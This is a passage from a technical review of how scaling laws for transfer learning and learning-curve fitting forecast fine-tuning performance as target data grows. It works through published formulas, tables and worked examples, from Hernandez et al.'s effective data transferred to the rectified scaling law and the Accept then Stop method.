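Several studies have varied the size of the target dataset, but they did not test whether a score predicts how performance changes with more data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 models from 11 source datasets on samples of CIFAR-100 and measured the correlation between scores and accuracy at each sample size. *Simple Transferability Estimation for Regression Tasks* reports a similar test that retrained the head on 100 to 400 images with ten random seeds. LogME and the paper's own linear regression score were the most stable of the four methods tested. Claßen and colleagues describe an experiment in the NCTI paper with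 2 to 500 images per class. Rankings generally got worse with fewer images, though the experiment covered one dataset with one random sample per size.

All three measure how well a score ranks models at the data size used to compute it. *Transferability Estimation Based On Principal Gradient Expectation* (2022) comes closest to the plot that extrapolation would need. It shows how the scores of its own metric and five existing ones change as the sample of CIFAR-100 grows, but it uses this to compare stability, so a score that hardly changes is considered good. Such a score would forecast accuracy poorly, because accuracy usually rises with more data.

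None of these studies used scores from small samples to predict accuracy on a larger one, so they don't show how large the errors would be. The case against such predictions rests on the formulas and the worked examples. In a simple direct test, researchers could fine-tune each source model on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 examples, compute the scores at the first three sizes only, and predict the accuracy at 8,000. They could compare the errors with those of two forecasts that ignore the scores, one that assumes accuracy stays at its 2,000-example level and one that extends a curve fitted to the first three accuracies. A score would be useful for forecasting if adding it to the fitted curve reduced the errors.

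## How do scaling laws for transfer predict the effect of more data?

Unlike LEEP and LogME, scaling laws for transfer include variables for the number of target examples, the size of the model and, in some versions, the amount of pretraining. Researchers fine-tune models at many combinations of these quantities and fit the law's constants to the results. They can then forecast the result for a combination they haven't tried.

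Most of these laws describe language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each next token. The laws usually forecast cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

### Effective data transferred

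*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) measures the benefit of pretraining in units of target data. For models fine-tuned on Python code, it estimates how much more Python a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* first trained language models of many sizes from random weights on Python datasets of many sizes, which gave a learning curve for each model size. It then pretrained models of the same sizes on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on $D_F$ characters of Python and recorded the loss. The from-scratch curve shows how much Python a model without pretraining needs to reach that loss. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is that amount minus $D_F$. If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters matches one trained from scratch on 50 million, the pretraining was worth 49 million characters.

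A simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model. The researchers fitted it separately for two kinds of pretraining data:

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in languages other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The formula applies only when target data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define this as having at most 10% of the data that a model of that size would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss.

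For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives $D_T = 19{,}000 \times 9.68 \times 774$, or about 142 million characters. This is 475 times the fine-tuning data, whereas the paper marks a ratio of about 1,000 on its plot of the measured losses. The fit covers three orders of magnitude in data and four in model size, so a twofold error is hard to see on its logarithmic axes. Anyone using the law for a single forecast should expect errors of about that size.

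### How much better, and for how long

A perfect transferability metric would rank the model pretrained on text and code above the one pretrained on text alone. The law also estimates the size of the advantage and how it changes with more data. These are its predictions for 40 million parameters:

| Python characters for fine-tuning | $D_T/D_F$, text | $D_T/D_F$, text and code | Advantage of text and code |
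|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 475 | 1,818 | 3.8 times |
| 3 million | 72 | 227 | 3.2 times |
| 30 million | 11 | 28 | 2.6 times |

The advantage in the last column is $11.05 \times D_F^{-0.084}$, whatever the model size. By this formula, the two kinds of pretraining would perform equally only at about 2.6 trillion characters, over 100 times more Python than the researchers had. The ranking therefore stays the same over any realistic range of data sizes, but the advantage shrinks as the data grows.

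The exponents also show that a tenfold increase in target data can raise a pretrained model's total effective data ($D_F + D_T$) by a much smaller factor. Going from 300,000 to 3 million characters raises the text model's total from 143 million to 218 million, a factor of 1.5. For the model pretrained on text and code, the factor is 1.25. For a model trained from scratch, it would be ten.

Increasing model size can raise $D_T$ more than increasing target data by the same factor. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4. To get the same increase from target data, the model pretrained on text would need about 130 times as much, and the model pretrained on text and code about 9,000 times as much. In the experiments, models trained from scratch on a fixed, small Python dataset stopped improving as model size increased, while the pretrained models kept improving.

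Some of this benefit might have come from Python already in the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on Python amounting to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the Python already there had explained all of the benefit, the effective data would have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer from text to code.

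The law has two practical drawbacks. First, it forecasts an equivalent amount of data, and converting that into a loss requires the from-scratch learning curve. The researchers tried to build a single formula for the loss, but the standard law for training from scratch fit their Python results too poorly. Second, measuring $D_T$ takes a lot of data. In the example, measuring the benefit for 300,000 characters requires from-scratch runs on well over 100 million, and an experiment of that scale is impossible for a hospital with 500 scans. The paper suggests a less demanding way to decide whether to collect more data, which involves fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the existing dataset and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from using a smaller model on all of it.

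### Ossification: when pretraining hurts

Pretraining made some models worse when target data was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Small pretrained models did not catch up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data they needed to approach their best loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, suggesting that pretraining leaves the weights in a state that is hard to change.

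Poor training settings might explain part of the effect, because the researchers used settings chosen for text models trained from scratch and did not test whether better ones would let the small models recover. They also note that large models might behave differently.

The formula for $D_T$ can't represent ossification, where $D_T$ is negative. All its factors are positive, so it always predicts that pretraining helps. Extrapolating it to large target datasets will therefore overestimate the benefit of pretraining.

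Later studies estimated how much data it takes for training from scratch to overtake fine-tuning. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared the two for models with 2 billion parameters in eight languages. Fine-tuning a multilingual model was better at first, but training from scratch on a single language overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers do not explain why the languages differ.

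The other estimate comes from a materials science paper, *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), about a model that predicts the energies and forces of atoms. After pretraining on less accurate simulations that take less computing, the model did better with 1,000 accurate examples than one trained from scratch on more than 10,000. Both error curves were roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes, and when extended they crossed at about 720,000 examples for energy and 317,000 for force. These crossing points are uncertain because a small change in either slope moves them a long way.

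### The transfer gap

Pretraining on more data may also stop helping. In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) studied this with computer-rendered images, which can be generated in unlimited numbers, already labeled. They asked when rendering more images would improve a model's performance on real photographs, and when the rendering itself had to change.

Preliminary experiments suggested three conditions for a law. With unlimited target data, the error should fall to its minimum. With unlimited pretraining and a fixed amount of target data, it should level off above that minimum. Without pretraining, the law should reduce to an ordinary learning curve. A product meets all three. In the notation of later work, it is

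$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ the number of fine-tuning examples. $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and Mikami and colleagues set it to zero. The exponents differ in meaning from those in the formula for $D_T$. Here $\alpha$ describes pretraining and $\beta$ describes target data.

$G$ is the transfer gap. As pretraining grows, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ approaches zero and $G$ remains, so only more target data can reduce the loss below $G f^{-\beta} + E$. Mikami and colleagues use the term for $G f^{-\beta}$ at a fixed $f$, so their transfer gap shrinks with more target data, while $G$ is a constant.

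The multiplication reflects fine-tuning, which changes the features as well as the head. If a user retrains only the head, the frozen features keep their errors from pretraining. Theoretical results for that case add a pretraining term to a target-data term, so more target data can't remove the pretraining error. For fine-tuning, Mikami and colleagues derive a bound that is a product, so enough target data can make up for weak pretraining. Their proof covers regression with a two-layer network, which is much simpler than the networks in their experiments.

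They pretrained image networks on 1,000 to 64,000 rendered images and fine-tuned them on 1% of three standard photograph datasets. The law fitted the results closely in most cases, and the trend continued in a test with up to 1.28 million rendered images. Larger networks had smaller transfer gaps. More varied lighting and backgrounds also reduced the gap, but textured objects increased it. They suspect that the networks learned to recognize objects by texture instead of shape.

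Suppose a classifier is 70% accurate after pretraining on rendered images and needs to reach 90%. If the fitted gap is above 10% error, rendering more images of the same kind will never be enough. However, the researchers had trouble estimating $\alpha$ and the coefficient $A f^{-\beta}$ separately, and fixed the coefficient at 0.48 for every setting, which may have biased their estimates of $\alpha$.

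### Barnett's measurements on language models

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted the same formula, including $E$, to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a public collection that includes copies saved at many points during pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned 15 of these copies on ten sizes of each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs.

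| Target dataset | $A$ | $G$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Maths papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

GPT-3.5 wrote the encyclopedia for the study, as a set of biographies from an invented world. The pretraining exponent $\alpha$ is similar across the five datasets, while $G$ varies by a factor of 15.

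It is safer to treat $G$ as the part of the loss that only target data can reduce than as a measure of how far the target is from the pretraining data, which is Barnett's interpretation. Two of the results don't fit that interpretation well. The cat genome has a small $G$, although DNA is very unlike text. Barnett's explanation is that the genome has little structure to learn, so most of its loss is in $E$. The Enron emails have a larger $G$ than the maths papers, although the pretraining data included the emails and almost certainly not the papers, which are newer.

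### From the fitted law to a forecast

The paper lists pretraining in tokens, but these constants make sense only if $p$ counts training steps of 2,097,152 tokens each. In tokens, the pretraining term would be close to zero even for the earliest copy, yet the results show a clear benefit from pretraining. The final copy is at 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The paper describes $f$ as data points in some places and tokens in others. Data points are more likely, because all the dataset sizes are multiples of the batch size, which is ten, and the smallest dataset would otherwise be ten tokens, less than a sentence.

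For the fictional encyclopedia at 143,000 steps, the pretraining term is $284.8 \times 143{,}000^{-0.730} = 0.049$. Adding $G$ gives 2.619. With 100 fine-tuning examples, $f^{-\beta}$ is 0.568 and the forecast is $2.619 \times 0.568 + 0.538 = 2.02$. With 1,000 examples, $f^{-\beta}$ is 0.428 and the forecast is 1.66. The same calculation for all five datasets gives:

| Target dataset | Loss, 100 examples | Loss, 1,000 examples | Reduction |
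|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.02 | 1.66 | 0.37 |
| Maths papers | 1.92 | 1.90 | 0.02 |
| Statistics textbook | 2.16 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| Enron emails | 1.72 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| House cat genome | 2.87 | 2.79 | 0.08 |

Collecting 900 more examples lowers the loss about 18 times as much for the encyclopedia as for the maths papers. The two losses at 100 examples, 2.02 and 1.92, do not predict this difference.

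Barnett fitted the formula's constants to runs below chosen limits of pretraining and target data, then tested its forecasts on the runs above them. On the encyclopedia, the lowest root mean squared error across several settings of the fitting procedure was 0.126, so a typical user might do worse. That error is about a third of the 0.37 reduction in loss forecast for ten times as much data, so the formula could support a decision on that scale. But the error is larger than the 0.121 reduction forecast for doubling the data from 100 to 200 examples.

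A version of the formula without $E$ had the same error to five decimal places, so the data can't show whether the encyclopedia's loss would level off at 0.54 or keep falling towards zero. The 95% interval for $E$ is also wide, from 0.05 to 0.81. This uncertainty hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 examples but could matter a great deal for one at a million.

The formula also fails near zero pretraining. After one step of pretraining, it predicts a loss above 160 on the encyclopedia with 100 examples, but guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The earliest copy in the study had 256 steps of pretraining, and the constants aren't reliable below that.

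Even an accurate forecast of loss may not reliably predict performance on a practical task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

### More pretraining or more target data?

Because the formula includes both $p$ and $f$, it can compare the two ways of improving a model. This table starts from 143,000 steps and 100 examples and doubles one quantity at a time:

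| Target dataset | Reduction from 100 more examples | Reduction from 143,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 0.121 | 0.011 |
| Maths papers | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Statistics textbook | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| Enron emails | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| House cat genome | 0.028 | 0.001 |

For every dataset except the maths papers, doubling the target data helps more than training for another 143,000 steps. It would also usually cost much less, because those steps would process another 300 billion tokens.

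Barnett turns this into a budget problem. Let $C_p$ be the cost of one pretraining step and $C_f$ the cost of one fine-tuning example. The best split of a fixed budget is the one at which an extra dollar reduces the loss equally on either side. Solving for that point gives the ratio of spending on target data to spending on pretraining:

$$\frac{C_f\,f}{C_p\,p} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{G}{A\,p^{-\alpha}}\right).$$

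If $G$ is zero, the ratio of spending on target data to spending on pretraining is always $\beta/\alpha$. This is 0.17 for the encyclopedia and 0.08 for the maths papers, so most of the money goes to pretraining. If $G$ is positive, the share spent on target data rises as pretraining grows. A developer whose best plan included 143,000 pretraining steps would spend about $9 on encyclopedia examples for each dollar of pretraining, but only 40 cents on maths papers.

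The calculation matters most to developers who pay for pretraining. The hospital would download a finished model, so it only has to decide whether to collect scans. The calculation assumes a fixed model size, and Barnett did not measure how $G$ changes with size. The image experiments by Mikami and colleagues suggest that larger models would have a smaller gap.

### What newer laws change

In the product formula, more pretraining shifts the whole learning curve down without changing the exponent $\beta$, so the curves of a lightly and a heavily pretrained model never cross. That rules out ossification, just as the formula for $D_T$ does. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, allow for it by making the exponent depend on pretraining:

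$$L(D_1,D_2) = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E.$$

$D_1$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $D_2$ the number of tokens in a second stage of training on new data. More pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but the loss then falls more slowly. For code, the fitted constants are $\alpha_1 = 0.106$, $\alpha_2 = 0.146$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.004$. The second-stage exponent is about 0.063 after 1 billion pretraining tokens and about 0.054 after 10 billion.

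Liew and Kato ran more than 450 experiments with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They left out one run at a time and forecast it from the others. For code, the typical error was 0.0016 with their law and 0.0022 with the product formula. For model growth, in which a developer builds a larger model by copying the layers of a smaller one, it was 0.0028 with their law and 0.0077 with the product formula. Their law was the most accurate in all eight settings, although forecasting a run from its neighbors is much easier than forecasting beyond the tested range.

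The new law also predicts that pretraining stops helping when $\log D_2 = \alpha_1/\alpha_3$, the point where ossification begins, and hurts beyond it. For code, the published constants put this point at around 300 billion tokens. But $\alpha_3$ is rounded to one digit, and because of that rounding alone the point could be anywhere from 17 billion to 14 trillion tokens. When Liew and Kato looked for this crossing in model growth, the differences between models were too small to separate from random variation. However, they found that a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch eventually overtook one grown from a smaller model. Their second stages use up to billions of tokens, so the law is of little use for predicting performance on a target dataset of a few hundred examples.

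Researchers also disagree about whether the terms should multiply at all. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted image classification errors with a sum:

$$\text{error} = e_0 + a\,P^{-\alpha} + b\,M^{-\beta} + c\,F^{-\gamma},$$

where $P$ is the amount of pretraining data, $M$ is the model size, $F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $e_0$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. In a sum, 1,000 extra target images reduce the error equally for a weakly and a strongly pretrained model. In the product formula, they help the weakly pretrained model more. Liew and Kato also tried a sum, with pretraining and second-stage data as its terms, and it had the largest error in all eight of their settings.

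The fitted exponents are another reason for caution. Yang and colleagues found a pretraining exponent between 0.41 and 0.62 for three of the four target datasets, but 10.1 for CIFAR-10. With an exponent of 10.1, doubling the pretraining data would shrink the pretraining term by a factor of about 1,100. A poorly determined fit is a more likely explanation than the one they suggest, which is that CIFAR-10's small images and ten classes cause dramatic jumps in performance.

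Another group of laws returns to the idea of effective data. Longpre and colleagues forecast a model's loss in one language from a weighted sum of its training data:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{target}} + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}} .$$

Each weight $\tau$ is the number of target-language tokens that one token of another language counts as. If $\tau$ for Spanish is 0.1 when the target is Portuguese, ten Spanish tokens count as one Portuguese token. The full law also counts a repeated token as less than a new one. The law is close to the formula for $D_T$ with $\alpha = 0$, because the amount transferred doesn't depend on how much target data there is.

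Longpre and colleagues tested forecasts on the largest models and datasets, which they had left out of the fit. They used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always predicting the average. On the largest datasets, their law scored 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a standard law that counts only target-language data. On the largest models, their law scored 0.89 and the standard law scored −0.99. This is a harder test than leaving out single runs, but the models were pretrained on a mix of languages, with no separate fine-tuning stage. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies effective data to fine-tuning, where it helps developers decide how much data to use from each subject.

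The choice of pretraining data can also change the exponents. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fine-tuned models of 12 sizes and calculated how the best dataset size grows with the computing budget $C$. It grew as $C^{0.48}$ without pretraining and as $C^{0.47}$ after pretraining on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. When the pretraining data also included jets from hypothetical heavy particles, which look more like the target classes, it grew as $C^{0.78}$. With ten times the budget, the best dataset would be three times as large without pretraining and six times as large after pretraining that included the heavy-particle jets.

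Those figures don't mean that each extra example helps more after better pretraining. If the loss is the sum of a model-size term and a data term, as in the standard law, the best plan shifts towards data when the loss falls more slowly with data than with model size. Without pretraining, the exponent for model size would be about 0.9 times the exponent for data, rising to 3.5 times after the most varied pretraining. Uslu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features partly substitute for extra parameters.

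The study covers one task, and the added jets were both more varied and closer to the target, so it can't separate the two effects. Its results still conflict with the hope that exponents carry over between source models, which came from the Python experiments, where the exponent for model size was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining. Exponents fitted for one source model may not hold for another with the same architecture but different pretraining data, so a forecast for a new source model requires some fine-tuning runs with that model.

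## How can you forecast the learning curve for your own task, and how far can you trust it?

A scaling law gives the shape of a learning curve, but its constants have to come from fine-tuning runs on the task itself. The hospital with 500 labelled scans can fine-tune its chosen source model on 125, 250 and 500 of them, fit a curve to the three error rates, and extend that curve to 2,500 scans.

### Fitting and extending a curve

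The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a test set and keep it the same throughout.
2. Draw nested samples of the target data, each about twice as large as the last and with the same mix of classes. Repeat the draw a few times, because small samples differ a lot.
3. Fine-tune on each sample, searching for good settings at each size.
4. Fit a curve with few constants to the average results.
5. Extend the curve to the size of interest and report a range, not a single number.

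Fitting the curve without the largest sample and checking how well it predicts that sample's result is a useful test before the last step.

Suppose the hospital measures errors of 30%, 25% and 21.5%, and fits the usual curve, $a + b\,n^{-c}$. The first doubling of the data removed 5 points of error and the second removed 3.5, so each doubling removes 0.7 times as much as the one before. If that pattern continues, the error levels off at 13.3%, and the forecast at 2,500 scans is 16.9%.

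The curve has three constants and is fitted to three measurements, so it passes through each one exactly, including the noise. In the next table, only the middle measurement changes, by half a point up or down.

| Error at 250 scans | Fitted floor | Forecast at 2,500 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| 25.0% | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| 25.5% | −10.5% | 13.8% |

On a test set of 500 scans, a measured error of 25% has a standard error of about two points, so half a point is well within the noise. The negative floor in the last row is impossible, which shows the data can't determine all three constants.

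Fixing $c$ at 0.5 and fitting only $a$ and $b$ narrows the forecasts to between 16.6% and 17.0%. The range is narrow because the exponent can no longer vary, and it would be wrong if the true exponent were 0.3. To reflect the uncertainty, a range therefore has to include forecasts from several formulas as well as several samples.

### From accuracy to the number of examples

The hospital may instead want to know how many scans it needs to reach a target accuracy. This is harder to forecast because learning curves flatten. If the estimated error is $0.05 + n^{-0.5}$, reaching 6% takes 10,000 scans. If the true floor is 5.5% instead of 5%, it takes 40,000, and if the floor is 4.5%, about 4,400.

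In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on real tasks. They fitted four formulas (a power law, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root) to results from 600,000 ImageNet images. At 900,000 images, where the true accuracy was 67%, the forecasts were off by one to six points. The same curves gave estimates of the number of images needed to reach 67% that were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

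The arctangent forecast accuracy best, but it was not the best formula for planning how much data to collect. Starting from a tenth of ImageNet, its average error was 3.2 points, compared with 23.9 for the power law. However, it estimated that reaching 67% accuracy would take about 4.5 million images, five times too many. The other three formulas usually underestimated the number needed.

Mahmood and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to collect data in several rounds and refit the curve after each one. The second is to raise the target slightly, by a correction factor, when calculating how much to collect. They chose the smallest factor that would have met every target on CIFAR-10, then applied it to other datasets. On ImageNet, relying on the power law led to collecting as little as 43% of the images needed with one round and 85% with five. With the correction and five rounds,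 the total was always at least 107% of that number.

The correction works much less well without the extra rounds. When the task was to map driving scenes from above, the corrected power law's single-round estimate was at least 24 times the data needed. For users with only one round, Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting eight formulas and using the smallest and largest estimates as bounds. In image classification, these bounds contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. But on a 3D detection task, the upper bound was 27 to 41 times the true requirement, which is too loose for setting a budget.

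These tests simulated data collection by interpolating between finished training runs. Real rounds would add the noise of fresh samples and retraining.

### Starting from a few examples per class

A power law is a straight line when error and data size are both plotted on logarithmic axes. In 2023, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues found in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* that the learning curves of fine-tuned image models often bend at a few examples per class and straighten only with more data. A line fitted to the early part is too flat, so it greatly overestimates how much data is needed.

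Their piecewise power law has a curved part and a straight part:

$$\log(\text{error}) = \begin{cases}\theta_1+\theta_2\log n+\theta_3(\log n)^2 & n\le N\\ \theta_4+\theta_5\log n & n>N\end{cases}$$

The two parts meet smoothly at the switching point $N$, so there are four constants to find. $N$ is hard to locate from early results, so the researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, on the learning curves of other datasets to estimate it.

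They fitted both formulas to models fine-tuned on one to five images per class for most of 16 classification datasets, then forecast accuracy at sizes up to the full dataset. The average error was 9.2 points for the power law and 5.8 for the piecewise version, a reduction of 37%. On ten object detection datasets, the reduction was 33%. Fitting to more data helped even more. With 30% of each dataset, the error fell to 3.2 points for the power law and 1.6 for the piecewise version.

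In the same paper, Jain and colleagues also limit how far they extend the curve. They calculate the forecast's uncertainty at each size, collect data only up to the size where three standard deviations reach five percentage points, and then refit the curve. On one aircraft dataset, without this limit, the power law estimated about 40 times the data needed, and the piecewise law, though the better formula, estimated 71 times. With the limit, the piecewise law's estimate fell to twice the amount needed.

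### The rectified scaling law

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found a similar bend in language models and used it both to forecast performance and to choose a source model. They fine-tuned 30 models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on FLAN (a mixture of instruction tasks), English-to-Chinese translation, and writing news headlines. They doubled the training set repeatedly from 200 examples to 1,638,400, searching over settings and doing three runs at each size.

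The bent part of the curve is called the pre-power phase. GPT-2's loss on FLAN fell by only 2% when the data doubled from 200 to 400 examples, but by 9 to 11% with each doubling from 51,200 examples onwards.

Earlier laws, for a fixed model, have the form $(B/D^{\beta}+E)^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. On logarithmic axes, the curve's steepness is proportional to the share of the bracketed sum that comes from $B/D^{\beta}$, the part that more data can reduce. That share shrinks as $D$ grows, so the curve can flatten but never steepen, and it can't fit the pre-power phase.

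The rectified law adds a term to the denominator:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E .$$

$D_l$ is the pre-learned data size, which represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. $E$ is again the floor on the loss, $\beta$ describes how quickly the model learns, and $B$ sets the initial loss. While $D^\beta$ is much smaller than $D_l$, new examples barely change the denominator. Once $D^\beta$ is much larger, the law behaves like an ordinary power law.

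Take $B=300$, $D_l=100$, $\beta=0.5$ and $E=1$:

| Examples | Loss | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 3.40 | |
| 2,500 | 3.00 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 2.50 | 17% |
| 40,000 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 160,000 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 640,000 | 1.33 | 17% |

The benefit of quadrupling the data grows at first and then shrinks. Despite its name, $D_l$ adds to $D^\beta$, not to $D$, so it has to be raised to the power $1/\beta$ to give a number of examples. Here, pretraining is equivalent to $100^{1/0.5}$, or 10,000 examples.

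Both laws have four constants. Across all models and tasks, the average fitting error in log loss was 0.007 for the rectified law and 0.036 for the earlier one, or roughly 0.7% and 3.6% of the loss. These errors come from fitting complete curves, so they don't measure how well either law forecasts.

### Choosing a model by its forecast

For forecasting, Lin and colleagues use a simpler method that they call Accept then Stop. It looks for the straight part of the curve and extends only that:

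1. Fine-tune the model on the largest sample the budget allows, and record the loss.
2. Halve the sample and repeat.
3. After three results, fit a straight line to log loss against log size.
4. Keep halving, and add each new result as long as it stays close to the line. Stop when one lies more than five standard deviations of the earlier residuals away, which signals the pre-power phase.
5. Extend the line to the full dataset. The model with the lowest forecast loss wins.

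You can try a short version with the losses published in the paper. The table shows what you get by drawing a line through each model's FLAN results at 51,200, 102,400 and 204,800 examples and extending it to the full size, which is eight times the largest of these.

| Source model | Loss at 204,800 | Forecast at 1,638,400 | Actual loss at 1,638,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT-2.7B | 1.681 | 1.545 | 1.544 |
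| OPT-1.3B | 1.742 | 1.527 | 1.513 |
| OPT-6.7B | 1.770 | 1.709 | 1.697 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.022 | 1.505 | 1.542 |
| LaMini-GPT-1.5B | 2.061 | 1.600 | 1.530 |

OPT-6.7B has the lowest loss of all 30 models at 200 examples but ranks 22nd at the full size. Its forecast correctly places it last in this table. The forecasts also show that Phi-1.5 and LaMini-GPT will gain the most from more data.

The forecasts don't identify the best model. Phi-1.5 has the lowest forecast loss of the 30 models, but OPT-1.3B has the lowest actual loss. Phi-1.5's actual loss is almost identical to that of Cerebras-GPT-2.7B, which was best at 204,800 examples. The actual losses of the ten best models are within 0.05 of each other, a smaller gap than the 0.07 error in the forecast for LaMini-GPT.

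Lin and colleagues compared Accept then Stop with three simple scores: the loss after fine-tuning on the largest sample the budget allowed, the loss before any fine-tuning (zero-shot), and the number of parameters. The table gives averages over seven budgets, from 1/512 to 1/8 of the data. "Gap closed" is 100% if the method picks the best model and 0% if it picks the worst.

| Method | Correlation, FLAN | Correlation, translation | Correlation, headlines | Gap closed, FLAN | Gap closed, translation | Gap closed, headlines |
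|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept then Stop | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 92% | 99% | 95% |
| Loss on a sample | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 76% | 99% | 79% |
| Zero-shot loss | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 | 85% | 84% | 71% |
| Model size | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 60% | 23% | 71% |

The correlation is Pearson's correlation between the score and performance after fine-tuning on all the data. Accept then Stop had the highest average correlation on every task, but its advantage in the final choice of model was smaller. On translation, picking the best model on the sample did equally well. On FLAN, the two methods chose equally or almost equally well when the budget was at least 1/64 of the data. With smaller budgets on FLAN, OPT-6.7B did best on the sample, and forecasting helped a lot.

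Lin and colleagues warn in their abstract that other selection methods can produce rankings that correlate negatively with performance after fine-tuning. The warning applies to zero-shot loss and model size, since they did not test LEEP, LogME or any other transferability metric. They argue that such metrics suit classification and regression, not models that write open-ended text. Zero-shot loss is the nearest equivalent, since it also takes one pass over the target data and no training. Its poor results are a reason for caution about scores taken before fine-tuning, but they don't show how LogME would do on a classification task.

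Accept then Stop also beat fitting the rectified law directly. With 1/512 of the data, the average correlation was 0.66 for the straight line, 0.59 for the rectified law and 0.52 for the earlier law. The formula that best describes a full curve has more constants than a few points can determine. The rectified law picked the best model on FLAN at the four largest budgets, though, so this result depends on the task and the measure of success.

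Each run takes half the compute of the one before it, so the whole series takes less than twice the compute of its largest run. If the largest run uses 1/512 of the data, choosing among the 30 models takes less than 1/256 of the compute needed to fine-tune them all on the full data. The method's main weakness is that its forecasts get worse when every sample size you can use lies in the pre-power phase. This may happen with a small hospital dataset, and a line through such points would probably underestimate the gain from more scans.

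### How reliable are forecasts now?

Loss is easier to forecast than the measure users care about. Lourie and colleagues found no close linear trend between pretraining loss and accuracy on 28 of 46 tasks. On those tasks, accuracy fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

The pattern also depended on details of the test. On the question-answering task CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Measuring loss on a different collection of text could reverse the ranking of two pretraining datasets.

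A more favourable result comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skip the loss and fit accuracy $Q$ directly to the training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a model at 50% accuracy would reach about 65% with ten times the compute. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the law on smaller runs and used it to forecast accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average forecast error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of mathematics word problems.

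Krajewski and colleagues used a single training recipe and a fixed ratio of data to model size, and they excluded near-chance results from their fits. Lourie and colleagues covered more tasks and several pretraining datasets. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and they suggest that a forecast is safest when only the quantity being extrapolated changes.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on 144 published pretraining runs, each with accuracy curves for 66 tasks. The network takes a new run's accuracies so far and the probabilities the language model gives to individual words, and returns a forecast with a range.

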